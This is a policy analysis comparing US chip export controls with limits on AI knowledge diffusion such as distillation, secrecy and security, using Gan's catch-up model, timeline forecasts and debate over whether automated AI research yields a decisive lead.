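In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried a much broader control, telling Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, calls this the first direct use of American export controls on model weights, and says it followed the discovery of ways around the models' safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American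 ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

The shutdown was temporary. Anthropic has since sold newer Fable models to the public, either because the department withdrew the letter or because it granted licences. The episode showed that Washington can cut off access within days, but also that such an order can cut off customers it wasn't aimed at when a company can't verify who its customers are.

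A developer could restrict access without a government order by reserving its best models for chosen customers or its own staff. Epoch AI thinks this would make it hard for a follower to keep up through distillation. But the developer would give up much of the revenue that pays for its next model, and Interconnects doubts that any leading company will stop selling access for other firms to build on. Companies might be more willing to delay a model's release briefly, and rivals can't train on its answers while it stays inside the company.

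### Security, secrecy and hiring

Better security has the fewest drawbacks of the knowledge controls, because it can stop theft without withholding knowledge from the leader's own researchers. Heim says some security measures would not reduce efficiency. American law currently requires little security. Lohn finds the cybersecurity duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act abstract, and recommends specific federal requirements for companies large enough to afford them. If Congress doesn't act, Lohn suggests that the cybersecurity agency CISA might issue binding directives, as the Transportation Security Administration has done for pipelines and railways.

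Stricter secrecy has bigger drawbacks. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Jordan Schneider argues that leading AI companies owe much of their success to an open internal culture, where researchers compare experiments and share what they learn. Dividing researchers into sealed teams would slow that exchange, and requiring security clearances would reduce the number of people the companies could hire. Heim agrees that fully classified research would be slower, and prefers to strengthen companies' security against outsiders while letting researchers talk freely inside them.

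Delaying publication would also hold back American universities and smaller firms, which would wait as long as Chinese ones for a new method and have fewer ways to get it early. Heim thought in 2024 that the United States already had "the worst of both worlds" because companies kept their methods from other American researchers but did not protect them well enough from spies. Since the leading companies publish so little, a formal delay would mostly affect academic research.

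Hiring rules could do the most damage to the leader. Such a rule might follow the Commerce Department's June letter, which treated giving a foreign resident access to a model as an export. Applying the same principle to research methods could force companies to take many of their own staff off important projects. Nearly half of the top AI researchers counted in 2022 had studied in China as undergraduates. Some of those excluded would probably take their expertise to Chinese competitors, so the rule might speed up the spread of knowledge it was meant to slow. Lohn instead recommends visas and a welcoming climate to keep foreign researchers in the United States.

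### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried before to control knowledge that is easy to copy. In the early 1990s it regulated strong encryption software as a munition. Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. The federal government investigated Zimmermann for three years but brought no charges. Supporters printed the program's source code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers overseas scanned the pages into computers. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000.

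An algorithm for training AI models could spread just as easily, because a description of it may fit on a few pages. The encryption controls did slow wide adoption, but they failed to deny the technology to a capable opponent. Companies such as Netscape sold deliberately weakened versions of their software abroad for much of the 1990s, so most ordinary users there went without strong encryption, even though determined ones could get it.

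AI differs from encryption in ways that favour the country imposing controls. PGP ran on a home computer and used mathematics that researchers had already published. A frontier model needs a large data centre, and only a few companies know exactly how they trained theirs. If one method leaks, a follower still doesn't know the hundreds of smaller decisions that make a training run succeed. When methods improve quickly, even a few months' delay can put the follower further behind.

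Chip manufacturing shows how much such know-how can matter. Thieves have taken designs from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, but Heim says blueprints are not enough, because engineers learn to run the machines by working beside experienced colleagues. Heim suspects that the need for hands-on experience protects AI less, because the field is young. Lohn adds a reason to expect this protection to weaken: companies are now writing down how their experts work so that AI agents can do the same jobs, and a thief can copy those instructions far more easily than an engineer's experience.

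## Compute limits and knowledge limits compared in one model

Chip controls slow a follower's own research, and knowledge controls slow its learning from the leader. Gan's model includes both, so it can compare how many months of delay each causes. The answer depends heavily on how much of the follower's progress comes from the leader, which nobody has measured.

### The follower's equation

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, an AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's progress each month is

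a_B × e^(γ_B t) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × max(F − F_B, 0)

where F is the leader's capability, F_B is the follower's and t is the number of months since the start. The part before the plus sign is own research, and the part after it is diffusion.

The follower's own research starts at speed a_B. Its research capacity grows by the factor e^(γ_B t) as it adds compute. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research has an elasticity of one half with respect to compute, so research capacity doubles every year. The ratio φ(F_B)/φ(0) measures how much the follower's AI models help its researchers, and it rises tenfold from the bottom of the scale to the top.

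The diffusion part doesn't include compute. F − F_B is the capability gap and δ, as before, is the share of it that diffusion closes each month, which Gan sets at 10.6 per cent. The "max" stops diffusion if the follower overtakes the leader.

A fixed share of the gap is a reasonable approximation for distillation, because a follower learns a lot from a model far ahead of its own and little from an equal one. It describes theft poorly, since stolen model weights could close the whole gap in a day.

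### Catching a leader that has stopped

The main results are easier to see if own research adds a constant amount, a, each month. Suppose the leader stops when the gap is G₀. From then on the gap changes at the rate

dG/dt = −a − δG

so after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when G(t) reaches zero, which happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up formula introduced earlier:

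T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

The ratio u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, measured at the moment the leader stops. If u is 4, the follower gets four-fifths of its progress from the leader at that moment.

The lag is shorter than this. A follower that was keeping pace before the halt was gaining a + δG₀ a month, so its lag is G₀/(a + δG₀) months, and

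T*/lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

Without diffusion, u is zero and the two times are equal. Otherwise, the follower gains less from the leader as the gap closes, so it must close the last part mostly through its own research. The more it relied on the leader, the longer that last part takes relative to the lag.

If the lag is six months and catch-up takes 12 months, u must be about 3.9, which means diffusion supplies 80 per cent of the follower's progress at the halt. The follower then covers 69 per cent of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. By the end, it is moving at a fifth of its original speed.

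Gan also derives that a small percentage cut in the rival's own research increases the catch-up time, T*, by that percentage of the lag. The same cut in diffusion increases it by that percentage of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. If the lag is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months, the difference is also six months, so a 10 per cent cut in either research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months.

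Chip controls cut research compute. At an elasticity of one half, a 10 per cent loss of compute slows research by only about 5 per cent. That loss adds about 0.3 months to the rival's timeline, half as much as a 10 per cent cut in diffusion would.

Larger cuts follow the same pattern. Halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 16, while halving research compute lengthens it to about 14. Halving both lengthens it to 20 months. This eight-month delay is longer than the 6.5 months obtained by summing the delays from each cut alone, because slower diffusion means the follower must close more of the gap through its own research, where a chip shortage does the most harm.

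### Gan's simulations

In the full equation, the follower's own research speeds up during the catch-up as the follower adds compute and its models improve. Gan simulated three policies from a starting point of 12 months.

| Change to the follower | What it means | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 12 months |
| Growth of research capacity halved | Compute doubles every 12 months instead of every six | 13.3 months |
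| Own research 25 per cent slower | About 44 per cent less research compute | 13.5 months |
| Diffusion halved | It closes 5.3 per cent of the gap a month instead of 10.6 | 14.9 months |

The middle two rows represent chip controls, and the last represents tighter security around algorithms. The cuts differ in size. Slowing research by 25 per cent requires a 44 per cent cut in research compute, because 0.75² is about 0.56. Halving research compute slows research by 29 per cent, and the same equation then gives a catch-up time of about 13.8 months.

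Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months, and halving research compute adds about 1.8 months. Both increases are smaller than in the constant-speed case because the follower's research speeds up, which shortens the slow last stretch.

### A leader that keeps moving

Most of the time the leader doesn't stop. If it advances at a steady pace ν, the gap grows by ν − a − δG each month and settles where the follower's progress matches the leader's:

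G* = (ν − a)/δ

Halving diffusion doubles this long-run gap, while halving research compute widens it by only about 7 per cent. The follower's own research supplies a fifth of its progress. Halving compute cuts that research by 29 per cent, which slows the follower by about 6 per cent. A slightly wider gap makes up for this because the follower gains more from diffusion when it is further behind.

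| Change to the follower | Catch-up time if the leader stops at once | Long-run lag if the leader keeps moving | Catch-up time if the leader stops after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Research compute halved | 14.1 months | 6.4 months | 14.6 months |
| Diffusion halved | 16.3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Both halved | 20 months | 12.9 months | 29 months |

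*These figures use constant speeds, a starting lag of six months and a research elasticity of one half.*

The lag takes a long time to double. It is 9.3 months after one year of halved diffusion and 10.8 months after two. A government that tightened security just before slowing its own companies would get results close to those in the first column, while one that tightened it several years earlier would get results close to those in the last.

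The simpler lag formula used earlier gives chips more weight. In that formula, halving the follower's compute adds about three months to the lag, because the follower can only do smaller training runs. Gan's equation doesn't limit the size of a training run. A follower with half the compute does research more slowly, but it can still build any model it has learned how to build.

Chip controls matter more if the leader slows down without stopping. Whatever the rate of diffusion, a follower overtakes only if the leader progresses more slowly than the follower's own research. In the constant-speed example, the leader can slow to a fifth of its old pace without ever losing the lead. Halving the follower's research compute lowers this minimum pace to about a seventh of the old one, while halving diffusion doesn't change it. Knowledge controls can delay a follower from overtaking a very slow leader,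 but only a cut in the follower's own research can prevent it.

In Gan's full calibration, the leader stays ahead even if it puts only 0.86 per cent of its compute into capability research, compared with the half it devotes at full speed. If it puts in 0.5 per cent, with a quarter of its compute in safety research, it loses the lead after about 20 months. Even if the leader stayed ahead at such a slow pace, the time the follower needs to catch up would shrink almost to nothing, leaving the leader little time to respond if the follower suddenly sped up.

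### How much of the follower's progress comes from the leader

Diffusion looks more important than compute in these results largely because of two judgments by the AI Futures Project. *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at about four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It attributes the longer catch-up time to China's reliance on distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America for much of its progress, but does not explain how it arrived at a year.

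Gan's diffusion share of 81 per cent is the value that makes those two judgments consistent when the lag is set at six months. The model's conclusion that knowledge controls gain more time therefore partly restates the AI Futures Project's belief that China depends heavily on American work.

The lag can be measured, and Epoch AI found that it averages seven months. Nobody has observed the catch-up time, because American developers have never stopped for long enough. If it were a year, a seven-month lag would imply a diffusion share of about 70 per cent.

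The ranking changes depending on where the lead falls within the AI Futures Project's range. The next table varies only the lag and holds the catch-up time at 12 months and the speeds constant.

| Lag | Implied diffusion share | Catch-up time with diffusion halved | Catch-up time with research compute halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | 18.6 months | 13.4 months |
| 6 months | 80% | 16.3 months | 14.1 months |
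| 8 months | 58% | 14.5 months | 15.0 months |

At a lag of four months, halving diffusion adds almost five times as much as halving research compute. At a lag of eight months, halving research compute adds slightly more.

The sensitivities explain where the ranking changes. A small percentage cut in diffusion beats an equal cut in research compute when

T* > (1 + ε) × lag

where ε is the research elasticity. With Gan's elasticity of one half, the catch-up time must be more than one and a half times the lag, which requires diffusion to supply more than about 58 per cent of the follower's progress. If research depends more on compute, as Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.67 suggests, diffusion has to supply more than 68 per cent. At an elasticity of 0.3, 42 per cent is enough.

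The 12-month catch-up time is a judgment that nobody can check, and it could be off by three months. If the true figure were nine months, with the lag still at six, the two kinds of cut would be about equally effective.

The ranking is more robust when the leader keeps advancing. In that case, halving diffusion widens the long-run gap more than halving research compute does, as long as diffusion supplies more than about 23 per cent of the follower's progress.

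Estimates of Chinese compute give some reason to think that 81 per cent is too high. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's pace at the same capability and date. At an elasticity of one half, a developer would need 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute to reach that pace. Parrack's nine-to-one ratio puts China's compute at 11 per cent of the leader's, which at the same elasticity would support a third of the leader's pace.

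If the rival's own research runs at a third of the leader's pace and the lag is still six months, Gan's equation gives a diffusion share of about 53 per cent and a catch-up time of 8.4 months. Halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time to 9.4 months, and halving research compute lengthens it to 10.3 months. On these numbers, chip controls delay catch-up with a leader that has halted more than knowledge limits do.

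Parrack also compares individual companies, and suggests that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and therefore does research perhaps 1.9 times as fast. The implied elasticity is close to Gan's. The follower's own research would then run at over half the leader's pace, and catching up would take about seven months. Other companies are much further apart in compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

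Compute is also a crude guide to how much progress a developer makes through its own research. A Chinese developer might have less experience with large training runs, or spread its chips over too many projects. It might also use most of its research compute to reproduce American methods. In Gan's equation, the resulting progress would count as diffusion, even though it required chips.

### If diffusion needs compute

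Economists who study how countries adopt foreign technology often account for a country's absorptive capacity, meaning its ability to put that technology to use. In *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), a country also closes part of its gap to the frontier in each period, but the model multiplies that rate by a term that can represent absorptive capacity.

Research spending seems to raise that capacity. *Productivity Implications of R&D, Innovation, and Capital Accumulation for Incumbents and Entrants* (2022) describes evidence that a country's research speeds up both its own innovation and its adoption of foreign technology, and that countries and industries behind the frontier catch up especially fast when they invest heavily in it. Economists who leave out the effect on adoption greatly underestimate the return on research. By the same logic, Gan's equation could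 greatly underestimate the harm to a follower that loses research compute. But the evidence comes from countries and industries, so it is a weak guide to the size of the effect in AI.

Gan's model can include this with a small change that gives diffusion its own compute elasticity, η, so that a 1 per cent loss of compute slows diffusion by η per cent. The table shows the effect of halving the follower's compute with this change in the constant-speed case, starting from a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months.

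| Elasticity of diffusion, η | Catch-up time if the leader stops | Long-run lag if the leader keeps moving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in Gan's model) | 14.1 months | 6.4 months |
| 0.25 | 15.5 months | 7.7 months |
| 0.5 | 17.0 months | 9.1 months |
| 1 | 20.0 months | 12.9 months |

If diffusion depends on compute as strongly as the rival's own research does, with an elasticity of 0.5, halving compute slows both by 29 per cent. Catch-up then takes 1.41 times as long, or 17 months, slightly more than the 16.3 months from halving diffusion through secrecy. Chip controls would delay catch-up by five months instead of two. The two measures cause equal delay when the elasticity of diffusion to compute is about 0.4.

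The long-run lag changes even more. Halving compute adds less than half a month to it when η is zero, but about three months when η is 0.5. Halving diffusion through secrecy still has a larger effect, bringing the lag to 12 months.

Nobody has measured η, and it must differ between channels. A follower that learns a method from a paper still needs experiments and a new training run, and with fewer chips it would take longer or have to train a smaller model. Copied methods may also help less in smaller runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. η might therefore be as high for published methods as for the follower's own research.

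Distillation needs much less compute if the follower already has a good base model. OpenAI distilled its "mini" models from larger ones, and they plausibly have several times fewer parameters. Human voters still preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, though the mini models do worse on tests of factual knowledge. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

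This suggests that η is low when a follower is mildly short of chips and much higher when the shortage is severe. A developer that has to shrink its models by half can still learn most of what the leader's answers contain. If it had to shrink them by a factor of 50, distillation would help only with narrow skills. The first large cut in Chinese compute might therefore slow diffusion only a little, while a second cut of the same proportion could slow it much more.

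### How a long pause changes the comparison

The value of each kind of limit also depends on how long the leader has paused research. Gan considers an agreement in which both countries stop capability research but continue to install chips. If the follower secretly resumes after a year or two, it has the same capability as when it stopped but much more compute, so it needs less time to reach the level at which the leader stopped.

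If compute doubles every six months, the follower has 16 times as much after two years and can do its own research four times as fast. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7, although the capability gap hasn't changed. Gan repeated the calculation for followers with the same six-month lag that rely less on diffusion.

| Diffusion share at the start | Follower's own research as a fraction of the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | After 12 months of pause | After 24 months of pause |
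|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months | 5.9 months | 3.6 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |

A follower that learns nothing from the leader stays six months behind while researching at 0.71 of the leader's speed, because it is repeating work the leader did when it had half its present compute. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and still learned nothing from it, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

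The shrinking catch-up time limits how long an agreement can last. In Gan's main example, neither country is willing to pay for enough monitoring once the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, which happens about 19 months into the pause. That date depends on made-up values for what each country gains and what monitoring costs. The decline in catch-up time depends on fewer assumptions, and is almost identical if AI developed at full speed takes 36 months instead of 18 to cross the capability scale.

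Chip controls become more valuable as the pause goes on because compute keeps growing. If the follower resumed after two years, diffusion would supply only about half of its progress, even in the main calibration. Halving its research compute at that point would lengthen the catch-up time from 5.7 months to about 7.1, while halving diffusion would lengthen it to about 6.5. At the start of the pause, halving diffusion would have the larger effect.

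Slowing the growth of the follower's compute lengthens catch-up even more, because the effect accumulates. If the follower's research capacity grew at half the normal rate throughout a two-year pause, it would then need about 9.4 months to catch up. The same policy adds only 1.3 months when the follower begins catching up immediately. A leader planning a short pause therefore gains most from better security, provided diffusion is as important as Gan assumes. A leader planning a long pause also needs to limit the follower's new chips.

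### What each cut would take

Comparing equal percentage cuts would be a good guide to policy only if the cuts were equally hard to make. Gan leaves out the cost and feasibility of each.

Halving research compute would be difficult. In Rhodium Group's enforcement scenario, China's total compute is halved by 2027 only if enforcement succeeds almost completely, and research might still lose less than half. A follower that divides its compute as the leader in Gan's model does at full speed would use 50 per cent for capability research, 45 per cent for customers and 5 per cent for safety. It could lose half its chips and keep all its capability research going by giving up the other two uses. That would be expensive, and a company that depends on customer revenue could not do it for long.

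Diffusion is harder to cut by a chosen amount because it has many channels, some beyond a government's control. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention among the ways China draws on American capabilities, because it plausibly matters a lot and is relatively fixable.

Gan's model offers a rough way to judge how much stopping distillation would achieve. The long-run lag is inversely proportional to the diffusion rate δ, so if stopping distillation would double the lag, distillation must account for half of diffusion. Anthropic's estimate that distillation halved the American lead implies this share. DeepSeek researchers reportedly expected a nine-month lag without distillation, which implies a share between one-third and two-thirds. Both the estimate and the expectation are rough judgments.

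If distillation does make up half of diffusion, American companies would have to stop all of it to halve δ. Stopping half would cut δ by a quarter. In the constant-speed case, that would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.8, a slightly smaller increase than halving research compute causes, and raise the long-run lag from six months to eight.

Preventing theft could matter more than any of these figures indicate. The AI Futures Project says that American companies are far from secure against a determined state, so China could obtain superhuman AI right after those companies build it. Gan's smooth rate of diffusion leaves out a successful theft of the leader's best model, which would reduce the catch-up time to almost nothing, however small δ had been.

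## Which policy instruments matter over short and long horizons

Gan's model applies every cut immediately. In practice, a crackdown on distillation can affect a rival's next model within months, while a new limit on chipmaking tools might not affect any model before 2029. A slow measure is of little use if AI takes over AI research in 2027, but it could matter more than any other if that doesn't happen until the 2030s.

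### How soon each measure affects Chinese models

The times below are rough estimates, counted from when enforcement begins.

| Measure | First effect on the follower's models | How the effect changes | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip sales | 6 to 12 months | Grows as the leader adds chips that the follower can't buy | Smuggling and domestic chips |
| Limits on remote access | 3 to 9 months | A sudden loss, which grows if the follower would have rented more | Licences, front companies and data centres outside the rule |
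| Limits on chipmaking tools | 2 to 4 years, but months for spare parts and repairs | Grows for many years | Stockpiled machines and Chinese toolmakers |
| Limits on model access and distillation | 1 to 6 months | Roughly constant against a moving frontier, but fades for any one capability | Resellers, open-weight models and the follower's own training |
| Security of methods and weights | Immediate if it prevents a theft | Lasts while security keeps up with attackers | Better hacking, insiders and independent discovery |

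Remote-access limits are the fastest hardware control because they take away chips that Chinese companies already use. The November rule's grace period for existing data centres ends in February 2027. If training takes three months, a model that was due to start training that month but lost its chips would otherwise have been ready in May. Sales limits leave installed chips running, so their effect builds more slowly.

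Controls on chipmaking tools take even longer to have an effect. A factory has to install and tune a new machine, process wafers on it and turn them into working chips before anyone can train a model with them. Existing machines also need spare parts and visiting engineers. Anthropic wants to restrict this servicing too, which could reduce Chinese output much sooner than a ban on new machines would.

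IFP, a Washington think tank, attributes an American lead of about eight months to a tenfold advantage in compute. It estimates that tighter controls on chips and tools could raise that advantage to well over a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. It also cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation could add about seven more months. In the best case, the lead would exceed two years.

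The lag formula gives similar results for chips. Widening the compute gap from tenfold to a hundredfold adds about ten months if algorithms improve 3x a year, and seven if they improve 10x. At least nine months of a two-year lead would have to come from chips, so IFP's best case requires fairly slow algorithmic progress or a gap well beyond a hundredfold. The gains from chip controls and a distillation crackdown may also partly overlap, because a severe chip shortage would itself prevent some distillation.

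### If AI automates AI research by 2028

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its AI timelines on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. An AI company would rather rely entirely on such AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

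Their main evidence is an 11-week study of Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that METR estimated Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, gaining about 29 points a year on an internal index instead of 15. The 95 per cent range was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about test difficulty gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, but the public report leaves out the evidence for this.

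METR guessed that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Until then, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model.

Lifland and colleagues combined several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate of AI's contribution, gives a median of February 2027. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures.

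The group's forecasts have changed considerably within a year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in the group's AI 2027 scenario, a figure later raised to 75 per cent. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), was only slightly shorter. A forecast that can move this much on one new report could also move back, so it is reasonable to prepare for 2027 but unwise to rely on that date.

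If the forecast is right, American export rules have about a year to make a difference. They cannot remove the roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counts inside China or stop Beijing from pooling them in one project. Rented compute is the largest source that Washington can still cut off quickly. It makes up 36 per cent of ChinaTalk's total, and losing all of it would add about two months to the lag if algorithms improve 3x a year. Halving Chinese chip purchases would take most of a year to have the same effect.

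A leak could move China's timeline forward by several times those two months. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. *The Closing Window* notes that a few chips are enough to run a frontier model. Chip controls would still limit how many copies China could run, which matters a great deal if those copies are doing the research.

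Faster progress also makes each month of secrecy more valuable. By METR's figures, a follower six months behind Anthropic would now trail by 14.5 points, up from about 7.5 in the past. It would therefore gain about twice as much progress as before by stealing Anthropic's model.

Strong security costs little compared with training a frontier model. IFP recommends that the government build a data centre to protect model weights from hostile states. RAND estimates that a proof of concept would cost $37 million to $50 million and a full-scale version $277 million to $345 million. Time may be scarcer than money. Parrack says AI companies would probably need help to withstand a state's attacks, and that slower development would give them time to improve their security.

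New export controls on chipmaking tools would make almost no difference to who automates research in 2027 or 2028, because a machine that reached a Chinese factory in 2027 would probably produce few usable chips before 2029.

### If it takes until the 2030s

Controls on chipmaking tools matter much more if advanced AI takes longer. IFP estimates that the United States and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, yet China has access to about a tenth as much compute as the United States. IFP attributes the smaller gap in access to approved sales, smuggling, foreign foundries that make chips for Chinese front companies, and cloud rentals. If Washington closed all four routes, the gap in access would move toward the gap in production. China's compute would then depend largely on what its own factories could produce, as in Rhodium's scenarios for 2030.

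According to IFP, the biggest remaining weakness in the tool controls is that the United States and its allies restrict sales of immersion machines to some Chinese factories but not to the whole country. These machines print chip patterns by shining deep ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would require countrywide controls, either agreed with allies or imposed by the United States alone.

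A government that expects advanced AI in the 2030s would still need to act early, because a chipmaking machine sold in 2027 can make chips for many years and later export rules can't undo the sale. A two-year delay in limiting chip rentals gives China two more years of using those chips, but the same delay in limiting tool sales could let China add chips well into the 2030s.

The compute gap also depends on how fast the leader can build. Doubling American compute affects the lag as much as halving Chinese compute, but new data centres need electricity. IFP cites projections that data centres could use 9 to 17 per cent of American electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5 per cent in 2024. It also cites a government review that found new transmission projects take about ten years. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. A power shortage in America could undo some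 of the effect of chip controls if China can make enough chips to use its own electricity.

Limits on knowledge are less durable over such a period. By the early 2030s, other researchers will have published or rediscovered many of the methods that American companies keep secret today. A leader can still keep the follower a few months behind, but only if it keeps finding new methods and protects each one.

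### Why fixed compute limits wear out

Falling compute needs also weaken any rule that relies on a fixed number of chips or operations. *The Closing Window*, by Barnett, considers an international agreement that bans training runs above a set amount of compute and monitors all large clusters. Better algorithms would let developers train a dangerous model below the limit, and eventually on clusters too small to monitor.

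| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time for a 100-fold fall | Time for a 100,000-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 4.2 years | 10.5 years |
| 10x | 2 years | 5 years |
| 60x | 1.1 years | 2.8 years |

The middle column shows how long a hundredfold shortage of chips could keep a follower from a capability the leader already has, even if the follower never got another chip. The last column shows how long it would take for a model that needs 100,000 chips today to need only one. The longer times are especially uncertain, because methods that work well in large training runs may save much less on a single chip.

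The same problem affects the November rule on remote access. Five months of rental at its threshold provides about as much compute as it took to train DeepSeek-R1. If algorithms improve 3x a year, the same rental in late 2028 would achieve as much as 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations do with today's algorithms, or 4 × 10²⁶ if they improve 10x a year. Developers trained the frontier models of 2025 with roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations. The bureau would have to keep lowering the threshold to prevent Chinese companies from training equally capable models.

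Barnett rates further algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make people forget a method. Losing track of chips is difficult but not impossible to reverse. New chips are much easier to track than those already sold, since only a few factories make chips. Barnett concludes that governments would probably also have to restrict AI research to hold back development for more than a few months. Chip controls on one country don't restrict research, so they can delay a dangerous capability there but not prevent it permanently.

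### Which advantages could last

A follower that eventually reaches every old capability might still stay behind in ways that matter. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, extend the comparison in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* between developers whose budgets grow exponentially and developers whose budgets stay small and fixed. Suppose the small developer's effective compute grows by a factor a each year and the large developer's by a larger factor b. If P is performance, the difference after t years is

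P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

where C₀ is the effective compute that both start with. Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if this difference eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Every measure with a ceiling, such as a test marked out of 100, is meek. Subject to some technical conditions, a measure without a ceiling is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), which is extremely slow.

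The same models can look closer together or further apart depending on the measure. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. Suppose two developers start with models that fail 20 per cent of tasks, and their effective compute grows 14-fold and 3.9-fold a year, the rates in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. If that relationship holds, their models would fail about 6 and 11 per cent of tasks after three years, and about 0.3 and 2.5 per cent after ten. Between those dates, the gap would shrink from about 5 percentage points to 2, but the slower developer's model would go from failing about twice as often as its rival to about seven times as often.

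| | Large developer's failure rate | Small developer's failure rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 0 points | 1 |
| After 5 years | 2.6% | 7.0% | 4.4 points | 2.7 |
| After 10 years | 0.3% | 2.4% | 2.1 points | 7.1 |

Between the fifth year and the tenth, the difference in success rates halves, but the small developer's model goes from failing 2.7 times as often to failing seven times as often. Its higher failure rate would matter more every year to someone who wants AI to work alone through hundreds of steps, though someone who checks every answer would hardly notice it.

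China has far more money than the small developers in this model, so it should catch up sooner than they would on measures with a ceiling. Over a long horizon, chip controls are therefore a weak way to keep a rival from gaining a capability that is dangerous as soon as it works at all. They have more lasting value in direct contests, where a small advantage can decide the result.

Delaying a dangerous capability mainly gives the leader time to build defences, such as repairing its software. IFP estimates that AI's hacking abilities double about every five months, so they would roughly triple during an eight-month lag. The leader would have to repeat the work for each new generation of models.

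### Whether automated research makes a lead decisive

Rhodium Group traces much of the disagreement over export controls to different expectations about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think fully automating this work could give a decisive lead to whoever does it first. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang and others treat it as another step in normal AI development.

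Automating research could temporarily enlarge a short lead. Suppose the leader gains 15 points a year and the follower is six months, or 7.5 points, behind. The leader then automates its research and gains 150 points in one year, after which good ideas run out and progress returns to 15 points a year. The follower goes through the same burst six months later. The gap grows to 75 points in the first six months, stays there for the next six, and shrinks back to 7.5 points over the six after that. The lead is decisive only if the leader uses it to do something lasting within those 18 months.

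Fewer chips could make the advantage last longer, because the AI systems that do research run on chips. If the follower's burst ran at half the speed, it would take two years instead of one, and the follower would end up 18 months behind instead of six. This is the core of Anthropic's case for chip controls. In Anthropic's testimony to a Senate committee, Tarun Chhabra (2025) called advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

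METR's estimate is the strongest evidence that such a burst has begun. The best evidence against it comes from Epoch AI's independent tests, which IFP says showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Both findings could be right. According to 凤凰网, most of the tests in Anthropic's index have clear goals and answers that a computer can check. AI can most easily train itself on such tasks, and IFP warns that gains there may not carry over to messier work. IFP also thinks full automation might only sustain the present pace, because experiments still need compute and discoveries get harder to make.

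Even a large lead in models would not automatically become military or economic dominance. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances should suddenly matter so little. Anthropic answers that a country could use a new capability within weeks, for example to find software vulnerabilities or control drone swarms. That is plausible for hacking, which needs little besides software, but much less so for drones, because the country also has to build them. Anthropic also says that the competition has no finish line, which is more consistent with a lasting advantage than with a single decisive victory.

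The evidence is stronger for faster progress at one company than for a permanent lead. A government might still reasonably prepare for a decisive lead, because it would have little time to respond after seeing one.

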